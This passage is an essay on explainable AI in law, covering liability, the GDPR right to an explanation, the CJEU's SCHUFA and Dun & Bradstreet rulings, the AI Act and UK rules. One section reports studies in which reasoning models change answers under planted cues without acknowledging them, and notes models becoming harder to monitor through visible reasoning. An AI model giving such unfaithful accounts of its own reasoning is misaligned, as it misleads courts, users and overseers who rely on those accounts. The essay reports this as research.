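They recommend that an outside examiner ignore the maker's explanations and test the system directly. English procedure can accommodate this, since each side can call an expert and the court can order disclosure. The objection therefore seems to me a reason to give the claimant's expert access to the system rather than to give up on explanations. But such access is expensive, and few people would pay for it to dispute a small loan.

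The objection also applies less to the collision than to a refused loan. Bordt and colleagues studied XAI methods that attribute a decision to facts in a table. The most useful parts of the car's explanation are the recorded estimates, the times and the formula, which are the same whichever XAI method is used. The company might falsify its log, but it cannot choose among several equally valid versions of the 0.82.

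### When the system writes the story

In 2021 an engineer had to piece together an account of a system's decision from the results of XAI methods. A language model that reads a scan can now write that account itself, so the Asimov explanation that Reed and colleagues thought unavailable is easy to obtain. But this explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately describe the process that produced the decision.

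Chua and Evans tested this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) on three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When the model switched to the answer the cue suggested, another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the cue had made the difference. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

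DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The other two reasoning models did so 47% and 68% of the time. The results varied greatly among the seven types of cue. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost none of the explanations mentioned the user's doubt. The tasks were artificial, and the models sometimes changed their answers for no apparent reason, so the cue may not have caused a few of the switches. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even without planted cues.

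Suppose a referral letter mentions that a senior consultant suspects an infection. The model diagnoses an infection and writes a careful account of the scan, but doesn't mention the letter. A court that relied on this account would look for the error in the wrong place. Training may encourage such omissions. Developers often use a model to score answers during training, and when Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score answers, it preferred those that did not mention the cue. People who favor clear and confident explanations may also be rewarding unfaithful ones.

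The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so in some cases there may be no written reasoning to check.

Reed and colleagues reply that people's explanations are reconstructions too. They cite psychological research that belief can distort memory, so drivers who think of themselves as safe may unintentionally revise their memory of an accident to fit that belief. If courts can use such evidence from drivers, an unfaithful explanation from a language model is not automatically worthless.

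The driver's account and the language model's differ in how a court can test them. Judges have long experience of how people misremember and lie. They can watch the driver under cross-examination, and a driver who lies on oath risks prison. A language model faces no such penalty, and its answers to further questions may be as unfaithful as its original account. But an engineer can delete the consultant's remark from the referral letter and run the model again, perhaps a hundred times, whereas nobody can rerun the driver's journey without the flapping coat. A court should therefore give less weight to a model's account of itself than to a driver's, and more weight to experiments on the model.

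### Later work by Reed and the co-authors

In 2023 Reed's two co-authors developed part of the argument into four risk categories for AI systems, based on whether people understand a system's inputs and how it ought to use them, and whether they can foresee the effects of its outputs. A program that composes music needs little regulation because people understand its inputs and can foresee its effects. Neither is true of a self-driving car, so its developers would need XAI most. A weeding robot has familiar inputs but may affect the farmland in unexpected ways. A video recommendation system has poorly understood inputs but, according to the co-authors, predictable effects, which seems optimistic. The categories also measure uncertainty better than danger. For example, the co-authors imagine a robot hairdresser that might stab its customers, a harm so easy to foresee that they suggest strict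 liability for the manufacturer.

Reed remained confident in explanations, arguing with Martins and Padovan in *Black is the new orange* (2022) that explainable AI should allow courts to decide AI liability cases under current rules until lawmakers enact new ones.

In *AI Fairness and Beyond* (2024), Reed moved from explaining individual decisions to explaining precautions. AI makers would have to explain and justify their efforts to make a system fair. The law's response would depend on how well the explanation dealt with the system's risks and whether the system operated as the maker said it would. This is a better answer to Bordt and colleagues than anything in the 2021 paper, because an outsider can check a maker's statement against the system's behaviour, provided the statement is specific enough to be proved wrong. If a company says that the font of a CV does not affect its hiring program,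 anyone with access can change the font and compare the results, but they could not test a claim that the company takes fairness seriously.

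## The right to an explanation in data protection law, 2016 to 2026

A job applicant who suspects a hiring program marked them down for their CV's font usually cannot run the program again with another font. In the EU, they may be able to make the employer explain the decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. EU lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Scholars disagreed for years about whether it contained a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court largely settled the question in 2025.

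### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data) to give people certain information when it obtains their data. Article 15 lets people ask for information later. If the controller makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for the person.

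Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

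Recital 71 lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

### The academic dispute

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, first circulated in 2016, Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to have algorithmic decisions explained. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs related to its predictions, so that a person could find out, for example, whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely.

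Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017) that people were entitled only to limited ex ante transparency, meaning general information that a controller could give in advance. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentioned it only in the recital. They reasoned that controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and its reference to "envisaged" consequences also concerns the future.

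This argument is strong for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, since people can make an Article 15 request after the decision. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), argued that information was meaningful only if it helped people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from its decisions so neatly. If a lender refuses everyone with two missed payments, an applicant who knows this rule and their own record already has an explanation. But a general description of a neural network might not help the applicant understand why they were refused.

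Edwards and Veale were more interested in whether the right would do much good than in whether it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that most people lack the time and expertise to challenge decisions one by one, and that an individual explanation is a poor way to discover discrimination against a group. A woman who learns why a bank refused her a loan still does not know how it treats women in general. They put more hope in requiring organisations to assess risks in advance and design systems better.

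### A counterfactual explanation of a refused loan

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a practical way to avoid the dispute. A counterfactual explanation does not require a loan applicant to understand the system or the lender to publish its code.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 40 points under this formula:

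points = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in current job − 15 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €32,000, has been in the same job for four years and has missed one payment scores 32 + 8 − 15 = 25. The lender could truthfully tell them that they would have got the loan with an income of €47,000, or with seven and a half more years in the job, or without the missed payment.

To choose among such changes, Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. As euros and years are not directly comparable, they divide the change in each fact by its median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the middle of the range:

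distance = Σ |change in fact k| / MADₖ

If these deviations are €10,000, three years and one missed payment, the three distances are 1.5, 2.5 and 1, so the missed payment is the closest counterfactual. This is useful if the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, because the applicant can contest the record. If the record is correct, the applicant cannot undo the missed payment and would rather hear about the income.

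A lender can also leave out something embarrassing. If its formula deducted points for living in a poor neighbourhood, all three statements could still be true even though none mentions the neighbourhood. This matters because the EU's highest court has since suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law when a national court asks it to. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the court's first chance to interpret Article 22 came in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others with similar characteristics.

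*OQ v Land Hessen*, which the CJEU decided in 2023, began when a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

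If the CJEU had accepted the argument that SCHUFA had not made the decision, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, and the lender generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

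The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies whether or not people invoke it. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore rely on one of the exceptions, and it has to answer requests for meaningful information under Article 15. The court did not decide how much the agency has to explain.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must be told

The CJEU considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford the contract. The agency gave CK information showing that her credit was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

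An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, but the agency gave her nothing more and the city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so she could check the agency's account.

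The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of the result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues were right that no article expressly grants a right to an explanation, but the CJEU used Recital 71 to help interpret Article 15, and read that article much more broadly than they had.

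The agency must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

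The word "actually" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, since a plausible account of some other calculation would not meet it. But a counterfactual explanation can be accurate and still omit a factor, as the loan example shows. A national court should therefore be cautious about accepting such an explanation if the applicant suspects discrimination.

CK also has limited means of checking what the agency tells her. The CJEU did not give her a right to the expert's list of other people's scores. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement is sensible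 because a company can no longer decide for itself that its secrets outweigh the person's rights.

The case also supports Edwards and Veale, because more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, she still had not been told why she was refused a €10 phone contract.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, adds duties to record and explain. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs should help with ex post transparency, but Article 12 specifically requires input data only for certain biometric identification systems, so an engineer might not be able to rerun a disputed decision. The Act also generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an injured patient may take years to sue.

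Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital, but not a patient, can rely on this to demand usable instructions from the maker of a diagnostic program.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if a human made a real contribution to the decision. It does not cover most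 diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk under the rules for medical devices in Annex I.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 12 and 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I.

The postponement does not mention Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally took effect on the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A company could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

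The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a bank could install an unchanged credit-scoring system in 2029 and perhaps owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

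### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with new rules in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026), these rules came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not affect decisions made before then.

The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now mostly allows them, although strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Under the new UK articles, the controller must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but the articles do not use the word "explanation".

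The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads the duty to inform fairly generously. Its draft guidance, *What rights do people have?*, would have organisations make sure people understand how the organisations reach decisions, including which factors and data they consider, without overly technical accounts of algorithms. This is close to what the CJEU requires, but the ICO was still consulting on its guidance in March 2026 (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). UK courts may take the CJEU's recent judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

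A decision now counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When assessing whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, so a bank employee merely confirming a credit score may not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what does count. However, the UK rules do not specify whether a credit score is itself a decision. If a UK court treated only the bank's refusal as the decision, the customer might again have to seek an explanation from a bank that does not know how the credit agency calculated the score.

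### How these rights differ from Reed's proposal

Reed has written little about the GDPR. In the 2021 paper, Reed and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an example of a legal duty to provide narrative explanations of AI systems, and describe Article 13 of the draft AI Act as "more nuanced". The CJEU's later judgment does not support that reading of the GDPR. The court thought it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed her score, which is not a narrative explanation.

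The comparison below therefore goes beyond anything Reed has written.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the controller used | The person whom the decision affects | Mainly courts and regulators |
| What triggers the request | A significant, solely automated decision | A significant decision based on a listed system's output | A liability claim, or a need for reassurance before use |
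| What the explanation is for | Contesting the decision | Exercising the person's rights | Assigning responsibility or regulating the system |
| What counts as enough | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account that the person who needs it can understand |

The GDPR does little for a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The car's failure to brake is not the kind of decision Article 22 was written for, even if its cameras recorded the pedestrian's face. A patient misdiagnosed by a computer program has a better case, because the program used their health data. But if a doctor made the diagnosis with the program's help, the hospital will say that the decision was not solely automated. The patient could reply that the doctor drew strongly on the program, as the banks did on SCHUFA's scores.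 Accepting that argument would be a reasonable extension of the SCHUFA judgment, but the CJEU has not yet done so.

Even when the patient has a right to an explanation, it may not be the one a court needs. Suppose the hospital tells the patient that the program would have reported a tumour if the shadow on the scan had been two millimetres wider. That could help the patient ask for a second opinion, but a court deciding whether the maker was negligent would want to know why the maker chose that threshold and how many tumours it expected the program to miss. The self-driving car's probabilities and sensor weights would help a judge with an expert witness, but the CJEU considers that sort of information insufficient for an ordinary person.

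The CJEU pointed out that access to data also helps people claim compensation under the GDPR, so CK might use the explanation to build a case against the agency. The CJEU also agrees with Reed's 2018 article that whether an explanation is good enough depends on who has to understand it. That seems to me a better basis for the law than a single standard for all AI systems, as long as courts and regulators can get the technical details that an applicant does not need.

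### Do people defer to computers?

If a human makes a decision on a computer's advice, the right to an explanation under the GDPR may disappear. In such cases, Reed and colleagues would simply have the court question the human, and they regard automatic deference to computers as a myth.

The SCHUFA case is evidence against their view of deference. The banks refused loans in almost all cases with low scores, although this does not prove that their employees trusted the computer more than themselves, as they may have been following a lending policy. For a court that wants an explanation, the result is much the same, because an employee who is asked why they refused the loan can only answer that the score was too low, and cannot say why it was low.

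Experiments with radiologists test individual judgement more directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to about 46%.

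In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Access to the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses.

Reed and colleagues are right that people do not automatically believe a computer, but wrong to treat the fear that people will defer to one as a myth. Reliance on a program seems to vary with the doctor and the task. A court should find out in each case how much the doctor relied on the program, for instance by checking how often the doctor had overruled it before.
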